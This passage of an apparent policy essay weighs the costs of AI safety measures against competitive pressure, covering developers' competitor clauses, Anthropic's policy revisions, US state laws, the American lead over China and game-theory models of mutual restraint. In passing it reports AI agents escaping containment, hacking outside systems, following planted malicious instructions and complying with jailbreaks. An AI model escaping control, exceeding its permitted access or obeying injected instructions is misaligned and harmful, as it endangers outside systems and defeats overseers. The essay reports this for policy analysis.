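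The resources that safety research takes are easier to measure, because it competes with capability research for the same chips. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a team working on the control of superhuman AI 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years. *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after the promise. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources towards safety in August 2026, but only after an unreleased model had escaped.

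Suppose a developer raises safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the minimum in one of the AI Futures Project's proposals, by cutting capability research from 50% to 30%. Under Gan's assumption about the pace of research, a year's progress would then take about three and a half months longer. If safety research also advances capabilities as much as the AI Futures Project assumes, the delay would be about two and a half months. That is at least four times the delay from monitoring in the earlier calculation, and it recurs every year.

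### Which measures survive a close race

| Measure | Cost | Likely fate |
|---|---|---|
| Containing and monitoring the developer's own agents | About 18 days a year in the example | Pays for itself if it prevents serious incidents |
| Filters against biological and chemical weapons | About 1% more compute | Survives a close race |
| Removing hacking material from training | 9.5 points on one hacking test | Survives a close race |
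| Publishing risk assessments | Some staff time and embarrassment | Survives a close race |
| Holding back a finished model | A month or more of sales | Survives for short periods |
| A quarter of compute for safety research | 2.5 to 3.5 months a year in the example | Needs a clear lead or a common rule |
| Security against theft by states | Slower research, plus money | Needs a clear lead, a common rule or government help |
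| Pausing until the developer can show that the risk is low | Possibly many months | Needs a clear lead or a common rule |

Containment and monitoring are the safety measures most likely to prevent more delay than they cause. OpenAI lost about 25 days of important training, along with a training run, to a series of incidents in under three months. The Hugging Face breach also led to a Senate investigation, and Basu reports that Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Preventing one such series of incidents a year would more than make up for the 18 days.

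One objection is that OpenAI chose to pause. A less careful company might have fixed the hole and carried on, losing very little, so the measure benefits a company overall mainly when regulators, customers or its own staff impose serious consequences for incidents. Developers can also neglect measures that would save them time, because managers see the burden of a precaution immediately but have to guess at the harm from an incident. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

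Companies have kept the less burdensome safety measures under competitive pressure. Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro even though it was trying to catch up. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 to promise less, it still committed to keep its filters, access controls and existing security whatever its competitors did. But it moved protection against theft by states into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cares more about safety than most companies do, but it did not think it could provide that protection alone.

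The burden of a safety measure can also change. When Anthropic's filters used 24% of compute, they would have been hard to keep in a close race. A year later, they used about 1%. Engineers may not be able to reduce the burden of a long pause in this way, because the burden is the delay itself.

### Clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards

Most leading developers have published a safety policy that says which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025). Nine gave conditions for stopping a release, and eight for stopping development.

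Some policies also let the developer lower its safeguards if a rival releases something dangerous first. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research centre GovAI, found explicit or implied versions of this idea at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The idea is based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. The argument is that if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, a second model that offers it adds little risk.

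The wording varies a good deal:

| Developer and policy | What lets it relax | Limits on relaxing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases or develops a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards | Must confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully raise overall risk |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security | Applies to its recommended security levels |
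| Meta, February 2025 | The catastrophe could happen without Meta's model | None specific to rivals |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No trigger needed, because the stricter measures are recommendations | Keeps a set of basic protections regardless |

OpenAI's clause, in its Preparedness Framework, has the most conditions attached. The company called the framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026 and used it to judge Astra in September. Google DeepMind has softened its position slightly. The February 2025 version of its policy said that whether it adopted safety measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The September version dropped that line but still says that some measures have limited value unless the whole industry uses them.

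Meta rates a model "critical" only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. If a rival's model could also make the catastrophe possible, Meta's may never reach the critical level, where the strictest measures apply, so the company would have no exception to announce. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies this definition in practice.

### What Anthropic changed about pausing alone

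Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, so the company would have to wait if its safeguards were not ready. Under a footnote, however, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, and would then press the US government to act.

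According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to begin with strong safeguards that the company could lower if others did not match them. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, begins with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, telling *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

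Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
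- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures. It will then wait until its own are at least as good, as far as it can tell.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the case the futility objection is about. Anthropic no longer has to pause in that case, though it may still choose to. A revision in April added that it might pause in other cases, and in the July version the company says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

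Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises Anthropic for abandoning a commitment not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Others dispute how firm that commitment was. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed to an earlier essay on such policies that promised to delay AI development "if needed", and thought it would be odd to read that as meaning only if other companies delayed too.

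Williams and Freund reacted negatively to the change at first but later came to favor it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would have triggered expensive safeguards. The new version requires regular reports on overall risk, including risk from some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But Anthropic still writes the reports and sets its own goals. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the reports.

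Events in August 2026 showed that a company's written promises are a poor guide to what it will do. OpenAI, whose policy has an explicit competitor clause, paused some of its most advanced training. Anthropic said that its most capable models did not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page risk report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI had recently had the worse incident, and its policy does require safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, but neither company could have been sure that the other would slow down.

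### Whether the clauses drive standards down

The case for a competitor clause is strongest when anyone can already download an equally dangerous model. If an open-weight model will explain how to attack a certain kind of network, a developer whose closed model refuses the same questions loses customers, including defenders, while a determined attacker uses the open one. Anthropic argues more broadly that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier.

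Williams and colleagues reply that a company rarely knows enough to use such a clause properly. It has to establish that the rival's model is as capable, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not raise the total risk. Developers struggle to judge even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025 because it could not tell whether the model had crossed a capability threshold. Rivals also keep some safeguards secret, and a company that wants to cut costs has a motive to assume those safeguards are weak.

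Even correct information may not be enough, because attackers may not know about the more dangerous model or may find it hard to run. They can also combine two models with different strengths. The argument barely applies to accidents. If two developers each run a model with an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%. The second developer is responsible for its share of that risk whatever the first one does.

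Competition can ratchet safety standards down. Suppose every developer's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse, and a newcomer releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 50%. A second developer could then drop to 55% and still be more protective than the newcomer, and a third could point to two weak rivals. The industry's standard would have nearly halved without anyone doing anything that looks outrageous. Standards can also slip gradually. If six companies in turn each accept a 5% increase in total risk as too small to matter, the total rises by 34%.

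Some parts of the policies instead encourage companies to keep or strengthen their safeguards. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is clearly better and costs about the same, although it will not necessarily delay a model to do so. OpenAI's requirement to announce any relaxation would expose it to criticism. When OpenAI introduced the clause, those who responded included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI (Fortune, 2025).

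So far, the ratchet has changed what developers promise more than what they do. Anthropic's July 2026 policy says the situation in which one developer pauses while others race ahead without strong safeguards "has not yet arisen". The company did not lower its protections when it rewrote the policy, and OpenAI tightened its own during 2026. Chinese developers' lag also limits how far a developer could use such a clause. Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than the best American models, so it could at most justify relaxing safeguards on abilities those models had some months earlier.

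A clause limited to misuse that a public model already enables seems defensible, provided that outsiders can check the comparison. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to permit a similar comparison with open models for security, but it is unclear whether it does so for safety measures. A clause that also covered loss of control would be much harder to justify, because another developer's carelessness does not make one's own model less dangerous.

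### American and Chinese developers compared

If Chinese developers were much less careful than American ones, letting them overtake American developers would add to the danger. The public record suggests they are less careful on average, but the leading American companies differ almost as much from one another in how careful they are.

None of the twelve companies in METR's comparison was Chinese. GovAI counted a thirteenth organisation with a safety policy, the state-backed research institute Shanghai AI Lab. Some Chinese companies have made promises in other forms. Zhipu, for example, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. But these collections contain no detailed policies from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot that outsiders could hold the companies to.

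In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for December 2025, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI and Meta were in the D range, along with the Chinese developers Zhipu (now called Z.ai), DeepSeek and Alibaba. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. The institute has long campaigned for a slowdown, and companies that publish a lot score better on the index, so it may understate what Chinese companies do privately. Even so, the other two American developers, xAI and Meta, scored closer to the Chinese companies than to the top three.

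Direct tests of models are better evidence about safeguards. When CAISI used a common jailbreak on several models in September 2025, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models tested complied with 8%. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in material they read. CAISI has a political interest in such findings, and the models are now old, but the choice of test alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

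Chinese law requires companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. These checks deal mainly with illegal and politically sensitive content, so they do less to address biological weapons or loss of control. Moonshot went further than most open-weight developers by removing hacking material, which suggests that at least one Chinese company will give up some performance for safety.

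American developers caused the worst known incidents of 2026. Their longer list of incidents weakens the claim that an American lead guarantees careful development, though it does not prove that they were more careless, because their models were stronger and they disclosed a good deal about what went wrong. The comparison is a reason to prefer that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google reach a dangerous capability before DeepSeek does, but a much weaker reason to prefer any American company over any Chinese one.

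### Common floors: the White House Accord and state laws

A common floor could stop caution from costing a developer its place in the race, but only for measures that the floor requires of everyone. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out what the White House Accord's four layers of control involve:

- controls on a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including measures to stop it from hacking other systems
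- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed

All six signatories have promised the same layers, so paying for an auditor should not put any of them far behind the others. But no Chinese developer signed the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". It sets no limit on speed, as Gan points out, and does not specify how safe a model must be, how long testing should take or what happens to a company that fails an audit.

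The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They might agree on a stricter minimum, though antitrust law complicates this. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

State laws are binding but require less than one might expect. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, which is small for a company seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

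CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by a Washington think tank, finds that the modest bills which mirror what companies already do have become law, while the strictest have failed. Its account of outside audits is a good example:

| Rule | Legally binding | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | Promised |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one |
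| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Optional, as in California |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | Yes | Required |

Legislators in California and New York considered requiring developers to use outside evaluators, but removed the requirement before the governors signed the bills. Illinois kept it. Every developer covered by the Illinois law has to pay for an audit, so careful companies are no longer the only ones with that expense. An auditor may also catch a company that ignores its own rules.

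Under SB 53, each developer writes its own framework and must then follow it by law. A cautious developer that writes strict rules therefore takes on stricter legal duties than a rival that writes looser ones, and this could discourage ambitious promises. Anthropic and OpenAI now each have a separate document for their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) says its main policy includes voluntary practices that go beyond what the law requires.

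These rules make it harder for a developer to secretly neglect cheap safety measures, but they do little to make developers adopt expensive ones. A company that delays a model's release by three months, spends a quarter of its compute on safety, or protects its weights from theft by a foreign state still bears the full cost itself, and its rivals can follow every current American rule without doing any of these things.

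OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day before the Accord, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called on governments to set safety and security requirements, and promised proposals for pacing the whole frontier. If Congress required this safety documentation and someone outside the company had to approve it, every American developer would face a similar wait. Careful developers would then no longer fall behind less careful American rivals, though they could still fall behind developers in China.

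## How much of its lead a leading country could spend on slowing down

A country that is eight months ahead of its nearest rival can stop frontier development for eight months before the rival catches up. Using the whole lead would be unwise, because estimates of it are rough and there would be no room left for mistakes. In late 2026, estimates of the American lead over China ranged from about three months to about nine. How much of that lead the United States could give up depends partly on whether it could regain it afterwards.

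### What the campaign for pacing asked for

The campaign began in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier*, in which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing the whole frontier, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They wrote that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

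A day later, Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman had also discussed the "need" to slow down.

In September Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He thought that delaying critical levels of capability by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to work on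 alignment. He also thought that coordinating the pace of development would not sacrifice the American lead.

In his November essay, Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation. The main new idea was a limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

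Anthropic then adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days, as an experiment. It also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said no incident had prompted this. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interpreted the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time that month. It also can delay for less time than the United States can, because its closest rivals are other American companies.

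### How much delay the proposals would cause

A 60-day wait does not delay AI progress by 60 days for each new model, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The estimates are medians of wide ranges, and they assume that the wait applies to every improved model from now on:

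| Wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining delays dangerous capabilities even less, by two or three days, because the company's other research continues. However, he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

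In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human experts, by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. They used the same model of AI progress as Lifland, so their results are not independent confirmation.

If only American developers had to wait 60 to 90 days and Chinese developers kept to their own schedule, the wait would use up 3.5 to 5 months of the American lead by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work. An eight-month lead would shrink to between 3 and 4.5 months, and a three-month lead would turn into a Chinese lead of up to two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would use up only about one month even if every American developer adopted it, so the United States would still be ahead on any current estimate of its lead.

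Critics of Amodei object mainly that his proposals are too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85 km/h. Häggström assumes there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then delay progress by at most 84 days.

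Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. No estimate of the American lead comes close to that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Even Amodei's extra year or two is longer than the lead, so the United States could gain that much time by itself only by slowing China down or rebuilding its lead during the slowdown.

### Forethought's case that a lead can grow back

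Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, argues that the United States can rebuild its lead. Parrack assumes that slowing down makes AI safer and asks only whether the country's lead is large enough to allow it. Parrack concludes that it is, because the country's main advantage is a lead of several years in compute, while its lead in research is only a few months.

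The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, but a leading American developer has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack uses the second ratio to compare research speeds. More compute lets a developer run more experiments at once and use more AI models as researchers. But research doesn't speed up in proportion, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute gives about 1.9 times the speed, if the two developers' AI is equally capable. Gan's model of the race uses a square-root rule, which gives almost the same figure (√3.5 is 1.87).

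A hypothetical leader that is eight months ahead and pauses for six months would still be two months ahead. If it then resumed at 1.9 times its rival's speed, it would regain 0.9 months of lead each month and recover the lost six months in about 6 ÷ 0.9 = 6.7 months. It would be eight months ahead again a little over a year after the pause began.

The leader still ends up with a smaller lead than it would have had without the pause, since it would by then have been more than 19 months ahead if it had kept going at 1.9 times the rival's speed. The example shows only that the leader can regain the lead it had before the pause.

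The result also depends heavily on the speed advantage. After a pause of P months, a leader that works v times as fast as its rival needs P/(v − 1) months to recover:

| Leader's speed (rival = 1) | Lead regained each month | Months to recover from a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.9 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 30 |
| 1.0 | 0 | Never |

A leader with a real speed advantage could gain time for safety without stopping. By the square-root rule, a single developer with 3.5 times its rival's compute could match the rival's speed with 29% of its research compute. Parrack suggests that the United States might instead set its research spending at, say, twice China's. That would leave the same developer 43% of its compute for safety and security, and its lead would still grow by about 0.4 months each month.

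This could let the leader take Amodei's extra year and still stay ahead. Suppose that a leader eight months ahead could reach a dangerous capability in 6.7 months at full speed. If it works 1.9 times as fast as its rival, the rival would need eight months to catch up to where the leader is now and another 12.7 to reach the capability, or 20.7 months in total. The leader could take 18.7 months, a year longer than it needs, and still arrive two months ahead. If the two worked at the same speed, the rival would arrive after 14.7 months, and the leader could add only six months while keeping the same margin.

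Others had made parts of this argument before. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* started from a growing ten-to-one American advantage in compute. Parrack's *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (2026) summarizes the Forethought analysis and credits the researcher Lennart Heim and the Institute for Progress with the view that compute is the main American advantage.

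### Why the American lead has not kept growing

American developers' lead over Chinese ones averaged seven months from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, and it rose and fell without steadily growing. If American developers had worked at 1.9 times the speed of Chinese ones over that period, their lead would have grown by about 32 months.

One reason is that followers copy the leader's methods, so the leader's research speeds up both. The earlier formula for the lag already includes this effect, and it gives a constant lag if the compute ratio stays constant. With Parrack's ratio of 3.5 in place of 10 and the same rates of progress, the formula gives a lag of 7.6 months, very close to the measured average. The inputs are too uncertain for the match to be strong evidence, but it suggests that the compute advantage has given American developers a fairly steady lead of several months.

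RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) pointed out that even in the United States, companies used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. A Chinese company can come close to the leader by concentrating its smaller supply on one good model, though it will then have fewer chips for experiments and customers.

According to Brookings, the shortage of compute has also pushed Chinese developers to get more out of each chip through better algorithms and engineering. This helps them catch up only if American developers can't use the same improvements. Epoch AI notes that if both sides benefit equally from an improvement, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so American developers can adopt them. Distillation can narrow the gap because only the follower has a stronger model to copy.

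This record counts against the idea that the United States is building a growing lead that it can use for safety. It counts less against the idea that the country could recover from a pause. If the lead stays at about seven months because followers copy the leader, then after a pause the leader would still have the chips that produced that lead. It would presumably regain its usual lead after a training run or two, especially if it had kept buying chips during the pause. But nobody has seen a frontier developer recover from a six-month pause, and a rival that caught up might attract customers and staff who would not come back.

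### Whether automated research would change this

Until recently, people did nearly all AI research, but as models take over the work, a developer can increasingly add good researchers by buying chips. A developer with 3.5 times its rival's compute can run about 3.5 times as many automated researchers, if their models are equally efficient. China's large supply of skilled people would then do less to make up for its shortage of chips.

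This seems to have begun. According to The Straits Times, METR, which has been assessing Anthropic's models and safety practices, reported in November that the models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If American developers can keep that gain to themselves, their lead should start to grow.

American developers may not be able to keep the speedup from AI research to themselves. Chinese developers can use American models in their own research, and their own models are good enough to do some of the work. A developer could limit this by keeping its best model for internal research, but the methods that model discovered might still leak. The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind on one comparison, but *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says that export controls and a crackdown on distillation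 could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. A growing lag through 2027 would support Parrack's speed estimate. If the lag stays the same while AI does more of the research, the estimate is probably too high, at least for predicting the lead.

### The case against spending any of the lead

American officials who oppose a slowdown usually begin by pointing to how short the lead is. After Amodei's September essay, House Speaker Johnson and Treasury Secretary Bessent both stressed the American edge over China. David Sacks, when he was the White House's AI chief, estimated that China was only three to six months behind. If the lead is three months, a six-month pause would leave the United States three months behind.

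The leading country may also have less time to slow down than the length of its lead suggests. China could steal a model's weights, or copy most of what the leader knows by distilling its models. A pause would give China more time to do so.

Critics also argue that a country that loses its lead might never regain it. Thiessen (2026) argues in a *Washington Post* column, *The AI danger that matters most?*, that a freeze on AI development would hand the advantage to Beijing. During the Cold War, the United States could have caught up with the Soviet Union in missiles by building more. Chris Brose, the president of the defence technology company Anduril, told an interviewer that AI is different because each generation of models helps to build the next. If China got ahead, its better models would improve faster than American ones, and the United States might never catch up. On this view, the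 last few months before AI can automate research matter far more than earlier ones, and a country would be foolish to give them up. Brose has an interest in the race because his company sells AI-driven systems to the military, but his argument still deserves an answer.

Whether a lost lead is permanent depends on whether the rival's better model matters more than the former leader's extra chips. On Parrack's figures, a Chinese developer that got ahead would stay ahead only if its AI sped up research nearly twice as much as American AI did. METR estimates that AI only about doubles the speed of research at Anthropic. The advantage from a Chinese model that was a month or two better would be a small part of that speed-up, since the American developer would still have its own models. For now, an American developer that fell slightly behind could probably catch up. If AI eventually makes research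 ten or twenty times as fast, a few months' difference between models could easily outweigh the chips, and Brose would be right.

The comparison also assumes that each American developer faces a single Chinese company. Parrack considers the possibility that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. At the end of 2025, all of China had only slightly more compute than OpenAI used. If Beijing gave all of it to one developer, OpenAI would have less compute than its rival and would not regain any of the lead it lost during a pause. This is an extreme case, because China would have to cut off its other developers and most of its AI services. American compute has also grown faster than China's since the end of 2025. But a pause that put China within reach of first place might persuade Beijing to pool its compute. American companies could hardly do the same unless the government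 exempted them from antitrust law.

### What haste protects

Parrack responds to the point about theft by arguing that if China can steal the lead overnight, the lead protects nobody, and racing ahead mainly means there is better technology to steal. Pacing would give developers time to improve their security. Anthropic says that its six-week delay let it move staff to security and monitoring, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Many of those issues may have been minor, so the number is little evidence of whether a foreign intelligence service could still get in.

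The opponents are still right that if a developer pauses without improving its security, a thief can take its best model while the developer makes no further progress. A developer that paused for safety research would therefore have to work on security first, or at least at the same time.

Haste has also caused delays. Parrack estimates that OpenAI lost weeks to months through its pauses, failed training runs and shelved model, and adds that the company has notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have misbehaved on their systems. A steadier pace might have avoided some of this and been no slower overall. This is a good argument for modest measures such as a 14-day wait or better monitoring, but a weak one for a six-month pause, which would last several times as long as OpenAI's two pauses combined.

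Slower research would leave the rest of the American advantage in place. Even if the best Chinese models caught up, the United States could run about nine times as many copies of its own models as China could, in companies and, if necessary, in the armed forces. Parrack thinks this would be enough to field several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. The extra copies would help less against dangers that a single system can cause, such as a new biological weapon or an AI that escapes control.

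All of these replies depend on China staying short of chips. Anthropic, which wants tighter export controls and would gain from weaker Chinese competition, has described two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States tightens the controls and disrupts distillation, and keeps its compute advantage. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese developers catch up with the frontier. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of US technology controls, Rhodium Group says Washington could enforce the controls strictly or trade them away in negotiations with Beijing, and expects something in between.

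Amodei relies on the controls too. In his November essay, he answered the objection about China by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions (as summarised in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He asked Congress to pass three bills for this purpose: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. A politician who opposes pacing because of China has at least as much reason to support such bills, since selling China large numbers of chips could shrink the lead even if nobody slowed down. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could pace AI progress by itself, points out that the country needs China's cooperation only if China might otherwise overtake it.

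### When to spend it

Using a month of lead to slow down is more useful at some times than at others. Amodei thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, but researchers would presumably learn more from stronger ones, which is a reason to save the time for later.

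But the later a government pauses, the more harm a mistake about its lead can do. Suppose it believes that it is eight months ahead and pauses for six, when its lead was really four. It ends up two months behind, which at today's pace means two months of progress to make up. If AI has by then made research four times as fast, the same gap equals eight months of progress at today's pace, and the rival's better models also help it move faster. A government that waits for the most informative moment to pause could by then be too afraid of falling behind to do it.

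Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing to China. With an estimated lead of eight months, this plan leaves a few months for negotiation before the lead becomes dangerously small. If the lead is only three months, the talks would have to show results within weeks.

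## Whether rivals would match one side's restraint

Lifland's plan for an American pause followed by talks depends on what China does during the pause. The pause could last for years if China slowed down too, but the United States would have to resume development within months if China kept to its own schedule or sped up. Several economists and philosophers modelled this choice in 2026, and their answers depend mainly on how dangerous the race is and how well each side can see what the other is doing.

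### Why a leader might wait for its rival

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can change speed at any moment, from zero (a pause) to one (a full-speed race). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than a racing firm. The firms face no danger while both stay at or below the threshold, but once either is above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

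A firm's profit grows with its own capability, at a rate α when it races, and shrinks as its rival improves, at a smaller rate β. If both race, each firm's profit grows at α − β. If both pace themselves, advancing only as fast as the safety threshold, profit grows at a fraction g of that rate, g(α − β), without any risk. Racing together adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth, so both firms are better off pacing if the risk of disaster is higher than that.

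If the rival will race regardless, a firm that slows to the threshold speed gives up more, (1 − g)α. If the risk is higher than even this, a leader does better to hold back for a while against a rival that never slows, because the leader alone decides, while it is ahead, whether the world's most advanced system is dangerous.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 40% a year, β is 20%, and the safety threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm. Suppose also that the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. The outcomes that can last, because neither firm gains by changing its own behaviour, are then:

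| Risk of disaster above the threshold | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Racing only |
| 10–20% a year | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 20% a year | Pacing, but not an all-out race |

If safety research moved faster, so that the threshold rose at nine-tenths of racing speed, the two boundaries would fall to 2% and 4%. Faster safety research would make restraint easier to sustain because the firms would give up less growth by waiting for it.

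When the firms pace, the leader waits while the firm behind keeps racing to catch up. One of the paper's examples shows how this can raise the leader's expected profits. The leader is on the safety threshold and slightly ahead. If it slows down and the follower does the same after drawing level, the leader's expected profits are about 7% higher than if it had raced from the start. If the follower draws level and keeps racing, they are 1.5% lower. In this example, slowing down is worthwhile if the leader sees at least a 17% chance that the follower will eventually slow down too.

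The follower in this example has no reason to slow down until it has caught up. A Chinese developer that kept racing during an American pause might therefore be doing so only because it was behind, and might still slow down once it caught up.

A pause also has to start early enough for the firms to choose it. Existing models stay dangerous during a pause, so firms far above the threshold face a long wait with high risk and no growth. If they are more than a certain distance above it, they prefer to keep racing.

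Fudenberg and Koh then let the firms hide their progress. A new model becomes visible to the rival, and starts to earn money and cause danger, only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead that its rival cannot easily close. In the example above, if the firms also discount future profits by 30% a year, pacing at a risk of 11% survives only if the delay is at most about six months. At a risk of 15%, it survives delays of up to about three years. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, so hidden models would threaten an agreement among American companies mainly when the risk was barely high enough to support one. A government could hide a project for longer. Outside evaluators inside each company, as Amodei proposed, would shorten the delay.

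This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams are safest when they know nothing about each other. But those teams choose a safety level once and cannot react, so they can use information about each other only to judge how much risk they need to take to win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, and the prospect of a response deters them from abandoning restraint.

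The firms in the model care only about profit, and they would slow down more readily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. On the other hand, the model has only two firms, and the threshold rises at the same speed whatever they spend on safety. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but governments want things other than profit.

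### When a moratorium would serve both countries

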